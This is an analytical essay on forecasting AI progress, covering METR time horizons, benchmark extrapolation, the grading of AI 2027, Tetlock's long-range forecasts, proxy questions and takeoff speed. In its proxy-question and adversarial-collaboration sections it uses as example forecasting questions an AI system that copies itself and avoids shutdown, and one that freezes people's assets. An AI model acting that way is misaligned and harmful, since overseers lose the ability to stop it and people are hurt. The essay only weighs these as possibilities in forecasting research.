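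The length of the tasks that the best model can complete is much less certain than the rate at which that length is growing. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the recorded human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. An error that grew with task length would change it, for example if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

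A doubling in task length may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so their progress in those years was probably less impressive than it looked. Growth since then has been fast even though each doubling is harder at these longer lengths.

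### When a trend bends

Extrapolation needs stability, and the doubling time has not been stable. In January 2026 METR published three estimates of it from overlapping data. Extending each for a year from the same five-hour start gives three forecasts:

| Period used for the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 35 hours |
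| Since 2024 | 89 days | 87 hours |

The November figure of about 40 hours was closest to the middle forecast. In January a forecaster had to judge how much of the past trend still applied, which could not be determined from the graph. The method therefore leaves room for personal skill, but there is little evidence of that skill in people's published judgements about bends in the trend.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but the best model then managed a little over two hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, predicted that growth would likely slow again in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of this by November 2026. Ajeya Cotra tried to allow for both faster and slower growth. Cotra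 (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. The outcome was near the top of that range, which is a respectable result.

Some trends change too sharply to be predicted by extrapolation, whichever period of data is used. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a related measure, the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. An extrapolation from data up to April 2026 put this horizon above 7 minutes by 2028 and at 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, probably reached between 15 and 40 minutes.

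In its risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated only six months ahead and warned that it could not rule out a significant break in the trend. Over six months, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the time horizon by 1.8 and a four-month one by 2.8, so the short range limits the error from choosing the wrong doubling time.

### Extrapolating benchmark scores

Most benchmarks report a percentage, which cannot keep doubling, so forecasters can extrapolate the log-odds instead. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and a score of 4% means odds of 1 to 24, so rising from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by about 2.04. The same multiplication takes a score from 10% to about 18%, from 50% to 67%, and from 90% to 95%.

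METR's curve supports using this scale because, in the equation above, a steady rise in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success every year, whether the task is easy or hard for the system. The success percentage hardly changes while success is rare, rises quickly in the middle of the range, and rises slowly again near 100%.

Suppose a new benchmark's best score is 2% in its first year and 4% in its second. Three ways of extending these results give very different forecasts:

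| Year | Straight line | Doubling score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 6 | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 8 | 16% | impossible | 75% |
| 10 | 20% | impossible | 93% |

Straight-line extrapolation suggests the benchmark will remain far from solved for decades, when steady progress would nearly finish it in ten years. In the middle of the range, it instead predicts progress that is too fast. After scores of 40% and 60% in consecutive years, a straight line reaches 100% two years later, while the log-odds method gives 88%.

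Trend extrapolation depends heavily on its starting figures. On a 50-problem benchmark, the difference between 2% and 4% is one extra correct answer, which could easily be luck. Scores may also level off halfway if a benchmark mixes easy problems with extremely hard ones, and they will level off below 100% if its answer key contains errors.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that systems solve nearly every problem and the score can't show further progress. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. A forecaster in 2026 can't extrapolate scores to 2035, because nobody has yet written problems hard enough to test the systems of that year.

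Time horizons partly solve this by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, but METR has also been running out of tasks that the best models fail. That leaves little evidence about the task length at which their success rate falls to 50%. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

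Adding longer tasks extends the trend but changes how it is measured. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Human times in the November set are also mostly estimates. If METR's staff misjudge how long the longest tasks would take a person, their errors could create a false bend in the trend or hide a real one.

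### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario of AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes companies automating programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the scenario's early predictions with events. For each quantitative prediction, it estimates how fast reality moved relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

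| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Central path of the authors' April 2025 model | 1.04 times that pace |
| Computing power | Continued growth | Mostly on pace, though the largest training run may not have grown |
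| Speed-up of software research from AI | Rising through 2025 | Behind schedule |

Overall, they put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They later added that by July 2026 a preliminary analysis gave about 75%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and several of their choices affected the result. They averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The time-horizon result depends on which forecast is used, because the graph they originally shared contained an error. Measured against that graph, the pace was only 0.66. The research speed-up was behind mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its level in early 2025, so part of that miss comes from a wrong starting point. They published a spreadsheet of the predictions and outcomes, and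 used the lower, category-based figure as their headline.

The scenario's 2027 events begin about 20 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, they would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from mid-2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the pace to fall, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. By November 2026, however, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given that outcome a probability of less than 4%.

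The grade measures how close the scenario came, but not whether a simple baseline would have come closer. On time horizons, the scenario beat the long-run trend of a doubling every seven months, because growth in 2025 was much faster than that and the scenario kept pace with it. Kwa and colleagues had publicly mentioned evidence of a speed-up, but many other forecasters gave it less weight. On SWE-bench, the scenario predicted much faster progress than occurred, and a forecast of no change from the starting score of 72% would have been more accurate.

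### From the graph to real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on time horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their models handle real research tasks inside the companies. Faisal reports that Naam calculates a time horizon at 80% success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. *AI 2027* implies horizons more than 110 times as long.

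Some of this gap may come from impossible tasks. If these make up 15% of the tasks at every length, 80% success overall requires 94% success on the rest. With the *β* of 0.6 used earlier, this makes the measured horizon about five times shorter. This effect is large but would explain only a small part of the gap, which is more than a hundredfold.

Naam's comparison is compatible with the good time-horizon grade for *AI 2027*, because a forecaster can predict the next point on METR's graph correctly and still be wrong about how much work AI will take over. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that AI does worse on messier work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

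To turn a horizon into a date for a milestone, forecasters must also judge how long a horizon the milestone requires, which the trend doesn't show. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because they shortened the doubling time from five and a half months to four. Kokotajlo also now thought a one-year horizon at 80% success would be enough, where he had previously required three years. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to the milestone, and they began using revenue and programmers' productivity as well.

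### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on an earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It describes what he expected to happen each year up to 2026. Kokotajlo has since reviewed it with the magazine *Asterisk*, and someone else evaluated it on the forum LessWrong. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, cites both reviews and concludes that the technical claims held up while the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

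Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then to act as agents. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and AI revenue by 2023 to cover training runs costing over $100 million. Nardo counts all of these as correct. But Kokotajlo also expected a great surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifted people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological versions. He now says he was basically wrong about propaganda and probably just wrong about persuasion.

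The essay is impressive but hard to score. It told one story without probabilities, so it has no Brier score, and a claim such as 2026 being "the age of the AI assistant" is vague enough that a sympathetic judge could count it as correct. Many of its correct technical predictions also follow from one belief, that larger language models would keep getting more useful. Kokotajlo recalls that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the essay seemed about right at the time. If so, part of his advantage over the public was that he knew a view insiders already shared.

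Nardo argues that this kind of advantage is shrinking. It came from taking graphs seriously when AI's future depended mostly on technical progress, but politics, economics and culture increasingly matter too. No graph shows whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash. *AI 2027* has the same weakness as the earlier essay. It predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. Nardo adds that a team spent months on *AI 2027* and looked only two years ahead, yet was less precise than Kokotajlo had been alone, looking five years ahead.

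That last point is weak, because admitting more uncertainty can be an improvement, and Kokotajlo's precise political claims in 2021 were mostly wrong. The argument also doesn't show that nobody can forecast the politics of AI. Superforecasters earned their records on short-term political questions, and may now have an advantage over people who follow AI trends. But Nardo's main claim is convincing, and politics could also make the technical forecasts wrong. An agreement to slow AI development would change the time-horizon trend, however well a forecaster understood the technology.

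The advantage is also shrinking because METR's graph is now famous and anyone can extend it. In 2021 few people extrapolated AI trends, so those who did stood out. Now the trend is a simple baseline that an expert on AI progress has to beat.

### Choosing the winners afterwards

*What 2026 Looks Like* drew attention because it turned out well. Many others wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and few people reread the essays that failed. If 20 out of 1,000 such writers had real skill, and a skilled writer had an 80% chance of producing an essay this accurate while the others had a 5% chance, then about 16 skilled writers and 49 lucky ones would succeed. A successful writer would therefore have only about a 25% chance of being skilled.

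Later forecasts by the same person are better evidence, because readers chose the person before seeing the results. On the same assumptions, a second success would raise the chance of skill to 84%. *AI 2027* was such a test for Kokotajlo. It correctly predicted very fast progress, but it overestimated the pace on most measures and was wrong about China.

Trends are selected in the same way. METR's graph became famous partly because its points stayed close to a line, and people stop citing a trend soon after it breaks. The success of the best-known trend therefore overstates how well extrapolation works in general. A fair test would choose the trends and the period used to fit each one in advance, then score all of them.

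## Long-range studies, and substitutes for feedback on distant questions

Philip Tetlock collected forecasts that allow something like this fair test. In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his main research on political forecasts of up to five years, he asked small groups of specialists and generalists about world politics 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of these questions resolved in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

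### Nuclear weapons and borders

Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, such as a change to the border between Russia and Ukraine. Tetlock counted people as experts if they had worked on the subject professionally, which made 15 of the 47 experts on nuclear weapons and nine of the 34 experts on borders. Everyone spent only roughly a minute on each country.

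| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which change came within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in Brier score per year of distance | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The nuclear experts were clearly more accurate than the generalists, and their warnings were more reliable. When they put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. The border experts had no advantage.

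Accuracy fell with distance in both fields, but 2.5 times faster on borders. The nuclear experts' Brier score rose from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25. Low scores are easy to get when few events happen, so these need a comparison. Someone who knew in advance that 12% of the nuclear questions would resolve yes, and answered 12% to all of them, would have scored about 0.105 at 25 years, about twice the experts' score. On borders, the same method would have scored about 0.17, compared with the forecasters' 0.15.

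The nuclear experts beat both informed outsiders and a simple baseline over 25 years, without having received feedback on a 25-year forecast. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the experts knew which few things to look at: whether a country had an active weapons programme, whether it feared for its existence, and whether allies, sanctions or aid could dissuade it. The engineering needed for a bomb is also much better understood than the causes of secession. This fits the theory that people can forecast well without practice of their own if the question splits into parts that others have already tested.

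In 2015 Tetlock wrote that nobody had shown an ability to predict geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious" (cited in Sempere, *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*). The nuclear result is limited evidence against this. The only new nuclear powers in the data were India, Pakistan and North Korea. Respondents answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues say they posed easy questions in a placid period of history.

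### Why slow-moving variables are a poor guide to AI

Tetlock's team chose quantities that seldom change, to give forecasters a chance of being right. A nuclear expert could start from "no change" and look for the few exceptions. In AI, some of the most important quantities double several times a year, so a forecaster has to judge how long the growth will last. The nuclear experts could also study countries that had built bombs or given up trying, but nobody has built human-level AI. The AI question most like the nuclear ones might be which countries will be able to make the most advanced chips in 2050, because it also has a list of candidates and known engineering requirements.

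The more accurate forecasters in the study also tended to compound yearly risk over time. If an event has probability *f* each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, so a yearly risk of 1% becomes 63% over a century. This is correct if the yearly risk stays the same, but it would give badly wrong answers about AI if the risk depends on how capable the systems are. Tetlock and colleagues warn that good forecasters may be especially vulnerable when rates of change shift.

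Forecasts of catastrophe are also hard to assess because we can't tell from one run of history whether a low forecast was well judged or lucky. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an 11% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No one used them, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have had a worse Brier score than the others, 0.85 against 0.73. Sempere makes a similar point about a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. People who forecast 0% will have the better record until it happens, and there is a 60% chance that it won't happen in 25 years.

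The experts' better record did not help with the more distant question either. On average, they put the chance of nuclear war within a century at 40%, and the generalists put it at 42%.

### Proxy questions

Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, written with colleagues, describes the subject as one with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". A *proxy question* is one that resolves soon and that people ask because its answer should bear on a distant one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Call the distant event *U* and the proxy event *C*. If *C* happens, then

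new odds of *U* = old odds of *U* × P(*C* if *U*) / P(*C* if not *U*)

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Suppose she would expect such behaviour in 49% of the futures that end in catastrophe and in 31.5% of those that don't, a ratio of about 1.56. If the behaviour appears by 2030, she multiplies her original odds of catastrophe, 1 to 4 or 0.25, by that ratio. This gives odds of 0.39, or a probability of 28%. If it doesn't appear, the same method lowers her probability to 15.7%.

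Before the proxy resolves, Alice's two possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her present one (35% of 28% plus 65% of 15.7% is 20%). This limits what a proxy can do for people who start with a very low estimate. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever moving to 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of 1% already contributes the full 0.1%.

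Alice's question would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty, although it looks informative. Rosenberg and colleagues measure this with the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. They divide the improvement Alice expects in her score from learning the proxy's outcome by the improvement she would expect from learning whether the catastrophe happens.

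Many small proxies could together provide strong evidence. If ten independent questions like Alice's all resolved the worrying way, her estimate would rise from 20% to about 95%. But AI outcomes in the same few years tend to share causes, so ten such questions may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for better proxies. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each named a plausible event that would change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, then further events to watch for if it happened, producing a branching tree. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters, nearly all official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change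 their own estimate of the risk.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites, but the baseline was low, since the best popular question captured only 0.28% of the possible information. For these forecasters, the most informative proxies were disasters, which are poor early warnings. The best interview question, on AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response to them, captured 6.3%. One of the best questions for 2030, on whether AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year, captured 3.6%.

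All these percentages also depend on people's own guesses about how the proxy relates to the distant event. When a proxy resolves, forecasters find out whether they predicted it well, but nobody scores the two likelihoods in Bayes' rule. These guesses may be unstable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked people worried about AI how they would react to a series of increasingly deadly AI incidents by 2030. In a version meant to take ten minutes, their median estimate of catastrophe was 37% if the incidents happened and 23% if they didn't. In a more carefully worded version meant to take an hour, it was 17% if they happened and again 23% if they didn't. The incidents therefore raised the median estimate in the first version and lowered it in the second. The group had only 11 people and the wording differed, so the change may mean little, but forecasters can't use a proxy unless they can say whether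 it makes the distant event more or less likely.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Those answers came from an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The institute ran it in April and May 2023 to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI risk. The 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The organisers expected the 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, to give more than 10% for existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

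The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising.

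The skeptics' median began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new government and public attention to AI risk, not to the skeptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's case well.

One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Some popular indicators did worse. Learning whether US economic growth would average more than 4% up to 2030 would not change the median member's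 forecast of catastrophe in either group.

Several questions together might explain more than 5%, and the participants may have missed better ones. But much of the disagreement concerned events after 2030. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% and 30%. The groups also differed over how far to trust a long theoretical argument without a real-world example, which no forecasting question due in 2030 can settle.

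Such stubbornness isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about their own collaborations. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

### Paying people to predict each other

One of the questions that each side found most informative was whether people they respected would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. *Reciprocal scoring* goes further and uses other people's forecasts in place of the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing good forecasters into two teams and paying each person according to how close they come to the other team's median. The organisers can pay the prizes at once, even if the question will never resolve.

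Whether this rewards truth depends on what people expect of each other. Suppose three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one person will work hard, and if everyone who works hard will reach the same number. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* says more informally that people who expect the others to strive for accuracy will settle on the most accurate answer.

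A little algebra shows where conformity comes in. Suppose a forecaster believes the right answer is *t* but expects the other team to say *m*. The forecaster gives weight *a* to being right and weight *b* to winning the prize, and wants to keep *a*(*f* − *t*)² + *b*(*f* − *m*)² as small as possible. The best forecast to submit is

*f* = (*at* + *bm*) / (*a* + *b*)

If everyone's errors are independent and lean neither way, a forecaster's best guess about the others is the same as their best guess about the truth, so *t* equals *m* and the forecaster does best by answering honestly. But someone who believes 60%, expects the panel to say 20%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about accuracy should submit 30%, and a bigger prize would move their answer even further from what they believe.

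Karger and colleagues recommend recruiting people with strong records, so that nobody has reason to expect a biased panel. They also answer the worry that forecasters will ignore information the other team lacks. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that all of them miss it rises to 61%. Searching also won't uncover test results for an AI model that a company keeps secret.

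In June 2021 they tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They promised prizes to one group for accuracy, to another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and to a third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the third. On a measure that also covered the width of people's forecasts, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

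The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder when careful work leads to the truth and the panel is known to be good. Neither condition holds for AI catastrophe. Both groups worked carefully, but the skeptics ended at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%. Anyone paid to match one of these groups should give that group's number, whatever they believe themselves, so the choice of panel largely determines the answer.

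### Letting the panel decide

LEAP, the institute's expert panel, will resolve its 2026 question on human-level AI by a majority vote of its own panelists on whether AGI has arrived. Unlike the teams in reciprocal scoring, these voters will be able to look at the systems they are judging. The vote should follow the facts if AI is plainly doing most office work by then, but in a borderline case the result could depend on who is still on the panel.

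A vote gives the question a clear way to resolve, but it doesn't bring feedback any sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives this century at all, which they thought 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-chance date is nearer 2057. This is approximate, since the median probability and the median date may come from different people.

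Panel votes can also confuse the people answering. In LEAP's first round, the average expert gave "rapid" progress 23%, which the institute at first reported as a probability instead of a share of panelists. The blogger titotal, taking up another critic's objection, showed how much the two can differ.

Suppose someone really believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it if not. On average, they expect 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35% of panelists, to choose "rapid". That is their best answer if the organisers score squared errors, as LEAP does. If the organisers scored absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. If the question were how likely "rapid" is to be the most common choice, the best answer would be 36% for someone who thinks the panel would pick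 "rapid" 90% of the time when progress is rapid and 20% of the time when it is not. The same belief about AI can therefore lead to an answer of 20%, 23%, 35% or 36%, depending on the question and the scoring.

At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, since the scenarios ran to more than three pages. The institute corrected the wording of its report, though this can't establish what respondents meant by 23%. It defended the design on the grounds that organisers can score the forecasts by counting votes, even though people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". It also argued that the error had little effect on its main findings, and titotal accepted that only one of 18 questions was at issue.

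titotal suggested asking people directly how likely rapid progress is, and adding a separate question about the panel that organisers can score. The 2026 question avoids part of the problem, because it asks for the probability of a majority vote instead of a share of the votes. It still doesn't ask respondents when they themselves expect human-level AI to exist.

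## Takeoff speed: evidence from measured research speed-ups and structured elicitation

Takeoff will happen at most once, so nobody can become good at forecasting its speed through practice. Forecasters can still split the question into parts and try to measure each one beforehand. Most forecasts of a fast takeoff assume an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the AI research. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of their research AI already does, so forecasters now have data on some of these parts.

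### What the speed depends on

A forecaster needs to know how much AI speeds up researchers and how far computing power limits them, since researchers must test their ideas in experiments and may have to wait for chips. The other main quantity is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is how much capability developers get from a fixed amount of hardware.

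Suppose hardware stays fixed and AI does all the research. To double software efficiency, cumulative research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI researchers now run twice as efficiently and do that research twice as fast. Therefore

time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

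The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times more efficient.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 183% longer | About 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 15 months |

If *r* stayed above 1 forever, there would be infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall to 1 or below. A fast takeoff requires *r* to stay above 1 for long enough before that happens.

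The table also leaves out the limit that computing power places on experiments. If research depends equally on labour and on computing power, doubling the labour alone raises the pace by only 41%. Each doubling then takes 26% longer than the last even if *r* is 1.2, and progress accelerates only if *r* exceeds 2. Better software may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would bring the threshold back towards 1.

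To estimate *r* from history, an analyst divides the doublings of efficiency by the doublings of research effort over the same period. The answer depends on what counts as effort. For example, if efficiency doubled nine times while cumulative researcher-years doubled six times, *r* is 1.5. But if effort also includes the computing power used in experiments, and by that measure doubled 12 times, *r* is 0.75. Companies have added staff and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the record which of them produced the progress.

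Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 model for the research organisation Forethought used a central value of about 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If *r* is equally likely to be anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58% chance of being above 1. Published estimates therefore leave it largely unclear whether progress would speed up or slow down, and the times in the table range from 15 months to thousands of years.

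### Developers who felt faster

Forecasters have also been wrong about how much AI speeds people up. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 tasks from open-source software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and the developers predicted 24%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

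After the trial, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had used the tools for weeks without noticing that they were slower, because they couldn't see how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. Daily experience with AI is therefore a poor guide to how it affects working speed. The trial covered few people, all working on large projects they already knew, so AI may not have slowed other programmers even then.

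METR started a larger trial in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less. METR thought the real saving was larger, because many developers refused to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, so researchers lose the comparison they need to measure the speed-up.

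### Forecasts of acceleration

In a 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. That meant *effective compute* growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines hardware and software. For example, it quadruples if the hardware doubles and the software needs half as much computing power for the same performance.

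The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When told to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert gave 20.5% and the median superforecaster 18%. METR concludes that finding out whether AI gains this ability would resolve most of the disagreement. But the experts' median barely changed. One person who gave both expert medians would have to think that the ability was almost certain to arrive anyway, or that it made little difference.

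The groups disagreed more under other conditions. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. The groups disagreed most about the consequences of such an acceleration. For each of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that human-level AI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects.

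With 18 participants, replacing one or two people could have changed these medians noticeably. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR selected people for experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, so the participants don't represent AI researchers in general. The medians are less useful than the finding about where the two groups disagree. Both groups could use measurements inside a laboratory to check whether research was accelerating, but would learn little from them about energy use or disasters.

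In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute used the fourth survey of its expert panel, LEAP, to find out less directly what panelists thought about AI speeding up AI research. It asked them about things such as programming scores, company values and data centres. The institute reports that the median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in 2025. Experts gave a 5% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

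These forecasts suggest that the median expert did not expect an intelligence explosion before 2030. But a stock-market bubble could raise the value per employee, as some panelists wrote, and heavy hiring could lower it. The forecast for data centres bears more directly on takeoff. The median expert expected the capacity of the largest ones to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or about 17% a year. Both groups in the METR pilot also thought a sharp acceleration in hardware unlikely. If they are right, a fast takeoff has to come mostly from software, so *r* and the limits on experiments matter more.

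### Measurements inside the laboratories

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that AI agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The agents still did very little high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI also had more computing power.

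By November the company was measuring success by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for serving models. An average across these tasks can rise just because researchers give agents more of the easy ones.

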